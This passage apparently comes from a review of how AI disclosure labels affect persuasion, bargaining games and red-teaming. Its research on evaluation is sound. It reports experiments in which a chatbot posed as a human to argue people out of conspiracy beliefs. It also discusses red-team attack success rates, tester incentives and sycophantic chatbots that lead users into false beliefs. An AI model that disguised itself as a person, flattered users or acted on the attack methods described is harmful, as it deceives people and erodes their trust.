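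Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. Laban argues that the introduction alone made them more open, whether or not they believed it. If so, a label can change behaviour without changing AI awareness. The correction for missed labels assumes that this does not happen.

The evidence for this is weak. People who only suspected that Sam was an AI may have written politely in case Sam was a person. Everyone also saw both introductions, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and behaved as they thought they were expected to.

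### Arguing about health conspiracies

An AI label could plausibly help a chatbot change someone's mind. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, predicted that it would, because people might feel less need to defend themselves against a machine. They recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed.

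Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, then argued against the theory over three rounds. Some participants knew they were debating an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this convincing, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. A control group talked to the AI about their experiences with the fire department.

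Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Confidence fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label, and rose slightly in the control group. Relative to the control group, confidence fell by 13.76 points with the human label, which was 5.88 points more than with the AI label (95 per cent interval 2.58 to 9.17).

A disclosed trial would have measured the AI's 7.88-point advantage over the control group and shown that a chatbot can weaken such beliefs even when people know they are talking to an AI. But it would have underestimated what the same program could do for someone who disguised it, including someone who wanted to spread conspiracy theories.

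The prediction about defensiveness also failed. Participants found the supposed AI slightly more threatening to their self-image and their freedom to decide for themselves, and considerably less neutral. In the researchers' analysis, perceived neutrality could account for about two thirds of the label effect. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, and those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner as more neutral because of it.

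### The 87 people who doubted the label

Ballot and colleagues excluded and replaced 87 people in the human-label group who expressed doubts about talking to a human. About 182 people remained in the group, so roughly a third of those who completed the conversation under the human label seem to have doubted it. In Kleinert and colleagues' first trial, only six of 359 people said they doubted that the exchange was live. A partner who argues back gives people more chances to notice something odd.

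The excluded people differed from the rest in gender, but not significantly in age, education or initial belief. The label effect remained after the researchers controlled for gender.

This check is only partly reassuring. People who see through a disguised chatbot may also be harder to persuade, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may have left the most gullible participants. The AI-label group still included people who would have seen through the disguise.

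By a rough calculation, if belief among the 87 excluded people had fallen as much as in the AI-label group, including them would reduce the label effect from 5.9 points to about 4. If their belief had not changed, the effect would fall to about 1.7. The exclusions could explain the whole difference only if these people had finished the debate roughly 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theory than before. That seems unlikely, so the human label probably did help, though perhaps by less than 5.9 points.

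### Policy messages with three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a 2024 experiment that used written messages instead of debates. In it, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written text about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The text was attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a policy expert, or left unlabeled. On average, reading it moved people's support for the policy by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

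The text was 1.04 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.89 points less persuasive to 0.80 points more, so the difference was not significant. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. When they excluded people who did not believe the label, the estimated difference grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). Among older participants, the text was 3.13 points less persuasive with the AI label, and this difference was statistically significant.

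Among people who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the text, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.11 points. This is the relevant comparison for a law requiring labels on AI-written text, because without the law such text would usually carry no label.

The result is weaker evidence about the effect of believing that an AI wrote the text, because almost a third of the unlabelled group already believed this. The label raised that share by about 64 percentage points. Dividing the label's estimated effect by 0.64, as in the correction for missed labels, still gives an effect close to zero, but the interval widens to a range from 2.7 points less persuasive to 3.1 points more.

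A trial that disclosed the AI would have been a good guide here. It would have found that the messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 points, and the unlabelled messages had about the same effect.

### What could explain the difference

The difference between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be. Among participants in both studies who did not doubt the label, the human label added 5.88 points in the health debates and 1.82 points for the policy messages. The difference is about 4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.2 to 7.9.

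Live dialogue, in which people have to answer someone who challenges them, does not seem to be enough on its own to make them care more about who they are dealing with. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people debated a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Beliefs fell in both groups, by about 10 points for conspiracy theories. The label made no significant difference, so a trial that told everyone they were talking to an AI would have reached much the same estimate.

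| | Health debates | Other debates | Policy messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Three rounds of chat | Two rounds of chat | One text |
| AI label | AI agent | AI tool | Expert AI model |
| Human label | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Expert | Policy expert |
| Advantage of the human label | 5.88 points | Not significant | 1.04 points, not significant |
| People who doubted the human label | About 32%, excluded | At least 21%, included | About 11%, included |

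Boissin and colleagues' human label was weak, however, because they never told participants that the expert was a person. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of participants in the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI, but the beliefs of many of the remaining participants were unknown.

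They also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model explains the data than another. It overwhelmingly favours a model without the label. But that model also left out the chatbot's writing style and several interactions, so the Bayes factor does not measure the evidence against a label effect alone.

Ballot and colleagues think the topic matters because people may pay more attention to the source when the subject is their own health. Earlier research has found less trust in medical advice with an AI label. The policy study deliberately used issues that few people feel strongly about, so readers had less reason to resist anyone's arguments. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three experiments compared health with other subjects under the same labels.

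The wording of the labels is another possible explanation. The policy study described its AI as an expert trained in US policy, which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain AI label causes. In the health debates, the human partners had elaborate backstories, and a journalist learning to discuss difficult topics may seem unusually fair-minded. Part of the 5.88 points could then come from a favorable view of these particular humans rather than a negative view of AI.

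What people are told about an AI can matter more than the fact that it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested warnings that a model was politically biased, and people who received the stronger version rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. An earlier study found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also reduced its influence. People who see only an "AI" label make their own assumptions about what the AI is like and what its purpose is.

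The chatbot's style could have added to the effect in the health debates. To keep the two groups comparable, Ballot and colleagues had a second copy of the model rewrite replies in a more human tone, which made the replies less polite. People who expected a courteous AI may have disliked this. But Boissin and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style and found no sign that it changed the effect of the label.

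The most likely explanation is a combination of a personal topic, attractive human alternatives and the exclusion of people who saw through them. People may also have become more wary of chatbots since the earlier experiments because of disappointing experiences and bad publicity, as Ballot and colleagues suggest. But customers in the 2019 sales calls who had used AI before reacted less to disclosure. Familiarity could therefore make the label matter more or less, depending on people's experience of AI.

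## Bargaining and cooperating with a machine

Being curt with a chatbot takes nothing away from it, but in a negotiation, whatever one side gives up goes to the other. People may therefore care who receives a concession, since it leaves a person better off but may benefit nobody if it goes to a program.

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the sum, as Treiman, Ho and Kool note in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023). One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

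Fairness and reciprocity (returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness) should weaken when people play against a program whose winnings go to nobody, because punishing or rewarding it affects no one. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which concluded that people play more selfishly against them and try to exploit them. It also describes a game in which groups of six had to avert a shared loss. Some groups were all human, and others included three AI agents of a kind that had succeeded at this before. The mixed groups did no better than the all-human groups, but their human members ended up with more money on average, probably because they left more of the cost to the machines.

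People may also treat an AI differently because they expect it to play differently. A low offer to an AI could mean that the proposer doesn't care what it earns, or that the proposer thinks it will accept any offer. Researchers can separate these motives by changing who receives the machine's earnings.

### Three stages and a shrinking prize

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka, nearly all of them students, bargain over 100 points. In the first stage, player 1 offers player 2 a share of the points. If player 2 rejects it, player 2 makes an offer in the second stage. If player 1 rejects that, player 1 makes a final offer in the third stage, and if player 2 rejects it, both get nothing. Each further stage multiplies player 1's share by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4.

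Suppose player 1 offers 30 points and would keep 70. Player 2 finds this unfair, rejects it and offers 60 points to player 1 in the second stage. If player 1 accepts, the payoffs are 60 × 0.6 = 36 points for player 1 and 40 × 0.4 = 16 for player 2. Player 2 has given up 14 points to reduce player 1's payoff by 34.

Two players who cared only about their own points would agree in the first stage. In the third stage, player 1 could offer almost nothing and keep nearly 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays. In the second stage, player 2 would therefore have to offer player 1 60 points, also worth 36, which leaves player 2 with 16. Knowing this, player 1 would open by offering 16 points, and player 2 would accept. Only two of the 390 opening offers that people made were that low.

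Fu and colleagues assigned 26 people to each of three treatments. People in one group bargained with each other. People in a second group bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model given only the rules of the game. They knew that nobody would be paid the AI's points. Everyone played ten rounds, with roles drawn again each round, and was paid for one round chosen at random.

In the third group, participants also faced GPT-5.4, but there was a 50 per cent chance that they would be paid an AI's earnings instead of their own. That AI had played the same role against somebody else. Points conceded to the AI could therefore end up with another participant. Fu and colleagues left people to work this out, so as not to hint at what they were testing. Most participants seem to have understood the rule, although many said it didn't strongly affect their decisions.

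### What people offered and what they accepted

Fu and colleagues counted any offer below 50 points as unfair. The table shows how people behaved when they made or received the opening offer.

| | Human opponent | AI, nobody paid its points | AI, a person might be paid its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair offers accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

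People offered humans 3.5 points more than they offered an AI whose points were worthless. The gap was 3.8 points (95 per cent interval about 1 to 6.6) after controlling for age, experience with ChatGPT and other characteristics. It combines the source effect, the label effect and the effect of nobody being paid for the AI's points. A group bargaining with humans whose points were also worthless would help to separate the last effect from the other two.

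The average offer was no higher when a person might benefit. This estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 3 points lower to 3.5 points higher, so the experiment could have missed an increase large enough to restore half of the lost generosity.

When nobody received the AI's points, responders accepted unfair offers from humans and from the AI about equally often. When a person might receive the points, they almost always accepted the AI's unfair offers, rejecting only three, compared with 18 when nobody received them. With 26 people in each group, a few who repeatedly rejected offers could account for much of this difference, but it was still significant when Fu and colleagues allowed for repeated decisions by the same person.

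Fu and colleagues suggest that proposers were in such a strong position, especially against the AI, that concern for a stranger was not enough to make them give it up. This argument is partly circular, because the researchers measured the strength of the proposer's position by how much the proposer earned, and human proposers earned more against the AI partly because they offered it less.

A simpler explanation is that helping a stranger requires proposers, but not responders, to give up money. A responder who rejects an offer of 40 loses money and could also deprive a stranger of 60 points, so even slight concern for the stranger is a reason to accept. A proposer has to give up one point for every point the stranger gains. People who care a little about strangers would therefore accept more offers without making better ones.

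### A person behind the machine

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people were less fair when dealing with a machine than with a person, even when somebody received the machine's earnings. The lack of a human recipient therefore cannot fully explain why fairness weakens. Their online experiment had 3,552 participants, 2,905 of whom played five games for money. An early version of ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of another participant, who received the payoff.

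The games included the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, one player can send money that triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they pick the same planet out of five.

The figures below come from the groups who knew whether the partner or ChatGPT was deciding.

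| | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer they would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

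Some of these differences must come from expectations. Picking a planet involves no sacrifice, so people probably chose the popular one less often because they weren't sure what ChatGPT would choose. They had reason to be unsure, since ChatGPT rarely picked it.

In the trust game, people returned 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, even though a person would receive whatever they returned. Expectations about what the other side will do cannot explain this, because the other side had already sent the money. People also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT had made the decision. Having a person receive the money therefore doesn't seem to be enough to restore normal fairness.

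The drop in offers was 2.8 per cent of the total in the ultimatum game, where a person received ChatGPT's earnings, and a similar 3.5 per cent in Osaka, where nobody did. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but neither result suggests that proposers care much whether a person receives the machine's earnings. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, which reports a trust game with 400 US residents, suggests another possible cause, that people see AI agents as cold.

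Studies of responders conflict. In Osaka, people accepted unfair offers more often from an AI with a possible human beneficiary than from a human opponent. But in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person. They set their minimum acceptable offer in advance and never saw a real offer, which may have made it easier to insist on a principle.

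### People who do not know which they face

Dvorak and colleagues also had groups in which partners could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them. Partners did so 41 per cent of the time, and participants expected it to be common. Yet participants behaved much as they would towards a human.

The researchers combined the choices in all the games into an index that is higher when people are more trusting, cooperative and generous. It was 0.71 towards partners who had openly decided for themselves, 0.63 towards partners who had openly used ChatGPT and 0.71 when participants didn't know which was the case. If participants who didn't know had weighted their reactions by the true chance of facing ChatGPT, their score would have been 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63, or about 0.68. Instead, they seem to have treated their partners as if they had decided for themselves.

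How the researchers asked the questions may have contributed. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding gave two answers for every game, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Being asked for both suggests that the answers should differ. The unsure participants gave only one answer, so nothing prompted them to distinguish between the two. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups and still found lower offers to the AI.

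If the finding holds elsewhere, researchers forecasting results in a target setting should group users who merely suspect they are dealing with an AI with those who think it is human, not with those who know. Customers would then treat a negotiation bot nearly the same as a person if most of them were unsure what it was.

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) calculated how much people's reactions to ChatGPT would, by themselves, reduce average payoffs. If both players behaved as people did towards ChatGPT, average payoffs would be 6 per cent lower than if both behaved as people did towards a human. The loss ranged from 3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 per cent in the ultimatum game.

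But actual payoffs in several games rose when ChatGPT took part, because it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt and offered more than people did in the ultimatum game. An AI can improve the overall result even when its partners treat it worse than they would treat a person.

### Playing to teach the machine

People may also change how they play because they think the machine will learn from them. In the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, participants responded to 24 offers to split $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group did.

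Participants may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment therefore included people who were told that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves. However, rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents, because participants received only 5 per cent of their earnings from one random round.

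The experiments also had a design flaw. Participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, but the control group did not. Some of those training the AI may have behaved more virtuously because they felt watched, rather than to teach the AI anything.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants again played in a way that would train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. Those who had trained an AI kept playing this way when they came back, even though they were told that their responses would no longer train one. Researchers therefore can't expect people to return to their normal behaviour just because they are told the training is over.

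It is less clear why people do this. Kool said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The task may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Later work supports this to some extent. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. For anyone who expected to make offers to the AI later, the profitable choice was to accept every offer, which would earn money immediately and train the AI to accept low offers. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, as someone would if they were following an intuition about fairness or sincerely wanted machines to reject unfair offers, rather than calculating their earnings.

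A company could easily create the same effect by accident. Suppose it tests a bargaining bot on volunteers whose consent form says that their conversations will help to train it. The volunteers may turn down offers that ordinary customers would take, which would make the bot's score too low. If customers will see a similar notice in real use, the test should include one too. Other users may want to teach a system harmful behavior rather than fairness. In 2016, people on Twitter deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

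### When people treat humans and machines alike

The same 2023 experiments are also evidence against a general bias towards machines. Across the two experiments, which had about 550 participants, acceptance rates for offers from the supposed AI and from other people did not differ significantly. Treiman and colleagues note that most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine, although one found the opposite. Some of those studies made the human proposer vivid, for instance by seating an actor across the table. In the 2023 experiments, both partners were icons on a screen, and an anonymous stranger may not provoke much more anger than a program.

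In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) had participants bargain over items such as antique lamps and cuckoo clocks with a scripted opponent. Only the label differed: some participants were told the opponent was a human, and others that it was an AI. The label made no significant difference to how often people lied or how well they scored, but they felt less engaged with the "AI" (2.96 versus 3.38 with the "human").

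The analysis included only 82 people, so it is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported test result implies that their scores differed by about a third of a standard deviation. The 95 per cent interval would run from 0.1 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 0.8 in the observed direction, which includes effects that a company would care about.

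Fu and colleagues cite two further studies with small differences. In one-shot ultimatum games, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found that people did not distinguish strongly between human and algorithmic opponents overall, but were more willing to give up money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings. Chen and Huang (2026) had people negotiate wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled negotiations between humans, except that the AI suppliers got higher prices when the human buyers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

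A finding of no difference can also hide a change over time. In the last five rounds in Osaka, responders were significantly less likely to accept unfair offers from humans than from an AI whose points nobody received, a difference that would not have appeared in a single-round trial. Fu and colleagues think people gradually came to see low human offers as deliberate and the AI's as less blameworthy.

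How the machine behaves probably matters as well. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment, mainly with Chinese university students, in which people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines disappeared when the AI agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. Fairness may not always be enough, since in the repeated game with false labels, disclosure reduced cooperation by about 10 points even when the bots rewarded it.

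Nationality may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 397 people in Japan with 403 people in the United States in a trust game, and found that cooperation with AI agents differed between the two countries. A company should be cautious about using Fu and colleagues' figures to predict how American customers will bargain.

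*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) also describes the evidence on human and AI negotiators as mixed. The evidence so far suggests that telling people they are dealing with a machine often makes them somewhat less generous and less emotionally involved, but the effect on whether they accept a given deal varies much more.

### What a negotiation agent's score measures

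Suppose an agent always offers 40 points and keeps 60, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did when it went first. If people accept 86.0 per cent of its offers, it earns 0.86 × 60 = 51.6 points on average from immediate agreements. If they accept 97.6 per cent because a person might receive its earnings, it earns 58.6, which is 7 points more even though it negotiated no better.

An agent's score against people who know it is an AI is therefore a reasonable forecast for settings where opponents will also know, but a poor measure of skill by itself. If people offer an agent 38.2 points and a human 41.7, and both accept, the agent scores 8 per cent less for the same decision.

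Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can also help the agent. Fu and colleagues cite Shen and Jin (2024), who found that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A trial that discloses the AI might therefore overstate the agent's skill.

Testing two agents against opponents who have been told the same thing removes this problem only if the AI label changes both agents' scores by the same amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent appeals to people's sense of fairness and earns 46 points from opponents who think it is human, but 39 from opponents who know it is an AI. A blunter agent earns 43 and 41. The first agent then scores higher than the second in a blinded trial but lower in a disclosed one. A company that has to disclose that its agent is an AI should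 choose the second.

Researchers can check some parts of an agent's skill without human opponents. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to respond 100 times to every opening offer from 0 to 100. It accepted an offer of 30 points only 62 per cent of the time. When it rejected an offer, it usually proposed 60 points for the other side, which would leave it with 40 × 0.4 = 16. Giving up 30 points for a chance at 16 looks like a mistake whatever the opponent believes. It could pay off only if it taught opponents to make better offers in later rounds, but people's offers fell as the rounds went on.

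The experiment shows less about how well GPT-5.4 makes offers. The model opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, so there is almost no evidence about how people would have responded to 35. To find out whether it asks for too little, researchers would have to vary its offers deliberately.

AI opponents could make such tests much cheaper. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running many negotiations between AI agents and using smaller human samples to correct for differences between the agents and people. This would let researchers try many strategies.

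An average score also leaves out people who refuse to negotiate with a machine. Fu and colleagues cite Erlei and colleagues (2022), who found that many responders preferred human opponents even when this cost them money. Researchers should count the people who leave, as in a trial of a service bot.

### Telling people whom the agent represents

Commercial agents normally bargain on someone's behalf. Fu and colleagues mention a Walmart chatbot that negotiates with suppliers and an agent that haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. A trial in which nobody benefits from the points the agent earns differs from both cases, and may underestimate how readily people would accept the agent's offers, as it would have in Osaka.

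A trial in which a fellow participant might receive the money could err in the other direction when the agent in real use represents a large company. The person who stood to lose in Osaka had nothing to do with the unfair offer. Walmart, by contrast, chooses its chatbot and is responsible for what the chatbot asks for, so a supplier may see rejecting a low offer as fair punishment. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Dvorak and colleagues tested an agent that represented a company.

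Researchers could fill this gap by randomly assigning participants to be told that the other side's earnings will go to nobody, to a named individual or to a company, and then paying out the earnings as described. They would need both human and AI negotiators in every condition to tell whether people object to the machine or to the company behind it.

The wording matters too. Fu and colleagues avoided emphasizing the beneficiary so as not to suggest how people ought to behave, which makes sense in an experiment about social preferences. But if an agent opens with "I am selling this bicycle for Anna," its trial should make the beneficiary just as obvious, even if that makes people kinder.

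The amounts at stake in a trial also need to be realistic. Participants in Osaka received an average of about 2,300 yen, including a fixed fee of 500. Treiman and colleagues cite research showing that people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved. A supplier with a year's revenue at risk may accept a poor deal from Walmart's chatbot, whoever profits from it.

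## Red-teaming: testers who set out to make an AI fail

Red-teamers normally have to know that they are dealing with an AI, unlike participants in a bargaining experiment. This usually makes the test more realistic, since most people who set out to misuse a chatbot know what it is. But a fraudster who phones a bank may not realise that an AI has answered, and testers who do know might not try the same things.

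Red-teamers, like ordinary users, know they are dealing with an AI. They differ mainly in their aim, which is to make the system fail rather than to get help with something like a recipe or a refund. Red-team results may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Provoking a failure and running into one

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a kind of "existence proof", for which a single example is enough. How often the failure happens in ordinary use is a separate question, because it depends on what users do as well as on the system.

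Suppose that 100 testers each spend an hour trying to make a pharmacy's chatbot fail. The figures are invented.

| | Reveals another customer's order | Gives a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who provoked it | 30 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| What sets it off | Deliberate, persistent pressure | A misspelt drug name |
| Customers who do this | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| How often the chatbot then fails | 30% | 50% |
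| Failures among all customers | 0.03% | 5% |

Testers provoked the privacy failure 15 times as often as the wrong dose, but customers run into the wrong dose more than 160 times as often as the privacy failure. Testers were trying more sophisticated attacks, so they rarely misspelt a drug's name. Nobody could calculate the bottom row from the top one without knowing how often customers do whatever triggers each failure.

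The pharmacy still has to fix the privacy failure. With 100,000 customers a day, the chatbot would reveal about 30 orders daily, and anyone who learned how to cause the failure could repeat it.

A success rate among testers also depends on how many tries they get. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the usual "attack success rate" is the share of goals that testers reach, not the share of attempts that work. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

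1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98 per cent. The same system could therefore score 1 or 98 per cent, depending on the number of attempts. The number 392 comes from a published comparison, criticised by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one method got 392 tries at each goal and the other was scored on one.

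### What a clean result rules out

Testers may also find no failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if 520 independent prompts produce none, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57 per cent. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. But a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass such a test 59 per cent of the time.

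This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Without reason to think users' prompts resemble them, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. In the pharmacy example, testers who always spelt drug names correctly could test for years without seeing a wrong dose.

Counting attempts is harder with human testers. According to Kaur, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

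The strength of a failed attack as evidence of safety also depends on how much more often the testers break unsafe systems than acceptable ones. Suppose they would break an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If they fail, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If they would instead break an acceptable system 85 per cent of the time, the odds fall only to two thirds (0.1 ÷ 0.15). Kaur therefore wants companies to try their testers on a system with a known weakness first, which would also identify testers who have stopped making an effort.

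### Permission, payment and what testers try

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls red-teaming a practice "predicated on mischief". Testers don't have to spare a machine's feelings, and because they have permission to attack it, they don't have to worry about embarrassment or losing an account. They may therefore try things that few users would, but someone with a real motive for misuse may persist much longer.

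No published experiment appears to vary what human red-teamers believe about their target. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. They identified thirteen ways the instructions and set-up vary, including the testers' expertise, their incentives and the time allowed (thirty minutes to two weeks). The thirteen do not include testers' beliefs about the target.

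Feffer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which AI models made 22,500 attacks, so it cannot show how a human tester's beliefs affect the results. It does suggest that instructions matter a good deal. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

Researchers could test how testers' beliefs affect red-teaming by asking them to get a harmless secret word out of a help desk. The same AI would answer everyone, but the researchers would tell half of the testers that they were dealing with a trained clerk. If the testers who knew they were dealing with an AI found more failures, or different ones, that would be a label effect.

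Payment may matter as much as belief. Feffer and colleagues found incentives ranging from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. Testers paid for each failure have a reason to produce variations on one successful attack instead of looking for a new kind. A fixed fee removes that temptation but gives testers little reason to persist, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that they may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that testers employed by the company under test may have conflicting incentives, which is another reason to hold back.

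*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a workforce that includes hired professionals, outsourced contractors, paid online workers and unpaid volunteers. Results from these different groups may therefore not be comparable. A company could test the effect of pay by randomly assigning testers to be paid for each failure, for each new kind of failure or a flat fee, and then comparing the range of problems each group finds.

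### Harm that builds up in trusting conversations

Testers who have only an afternoon are unlikely to find harm that takes weeks to develop. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two reported suicides of people who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months. These reports suggest that whole conversations may reveal risks that single replies do not, though they do not establish that the chatbots were to blame.

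Some problems take only a few messages to appear. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test built from real conversations, researchers collected 229 exchanges that started without a problem and had their first violation later, within two to five turns. They selected the conversations for this pattern, so the number doesn't measure how common it is. But a test that scored only the first reply would have missed the problem in all 229.

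Giving testers more time might not be enough, because they are on their guard. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people talking to a chatbot that tends to tell them what they want to hear. Simulated users who knew it might do this became convinced of something false much less often than users who did not know, although some were still convinced. Red-teamers resemble the users who knew. They can notice flattery, but their own reactions cannot show them how months of it would affect someone who trusts the chatbot.

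### Comparing tests with real conversations

Kaur compared two widely used collections of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the users' queries. This gap is not surprising, because test prompts on a few harmful subjects are bound to resemble each other. It confirms that these collections do not represent ordinary use, but they may still be close to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

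Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed the same chatbots from testing into use. In an online course, 87 university educators built 214 chatbots, 36 of which reached students, instructors or staff. The educators had tried 91 per cent of the routine uses that these users later made, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial uses (26 per cent), which included seeking answers and getting the chatbot to write an assignment. Each type of use counted once per chatbot.

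Many builders had foreseen that their chatbots might give users the answer, but had not tested for it. In 92 per cent of the failures of this kind, the chatbot's instructions prohibited giving the answer. Users sought answers from eight chatbots, and builders had tested only two of them for this problem.

Builders and users both knew they were dealing with an AI, so AI awareness is unlikely to explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues think educators naturally imitate the cooperative student they teach for, not one looking for a shortcut. Part of the gap may also be due to users having more conversations with each chatbot. Users held 902 conversations with the 36 chatbots, about 25 per chatbot, while builders held 713 across all 214, about three per chatbot.

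The builders were not trained red-teamers, so the study is better evidence about people testing their own products than about professional red-teaming. It does show, however, that ordinary users with something to gain can be more adversarial than testers. Users may also attack a chatbot just for the sake of it. *RICoTA* (2025) draws on conversations in which users of a social chatbot called Luda tried to test, tame and manipulate it. It describes a "love-hate" relationship that artificial test data do not capture well.

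Xiao and colleagues recommend basing red-teaming exercises on what earlier users tried. This would make the exercises more realistic, but the success rate would still not measure how often users succeed unless the testers also tried each approach as often as users do.

### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called ARIA that tests the same AI applications in several ways. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* gives the red-teaming question as "Can the application be induced to produce violative outcomes?" Field testing examines whether people come across helpful or harmful information in regular use. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts.

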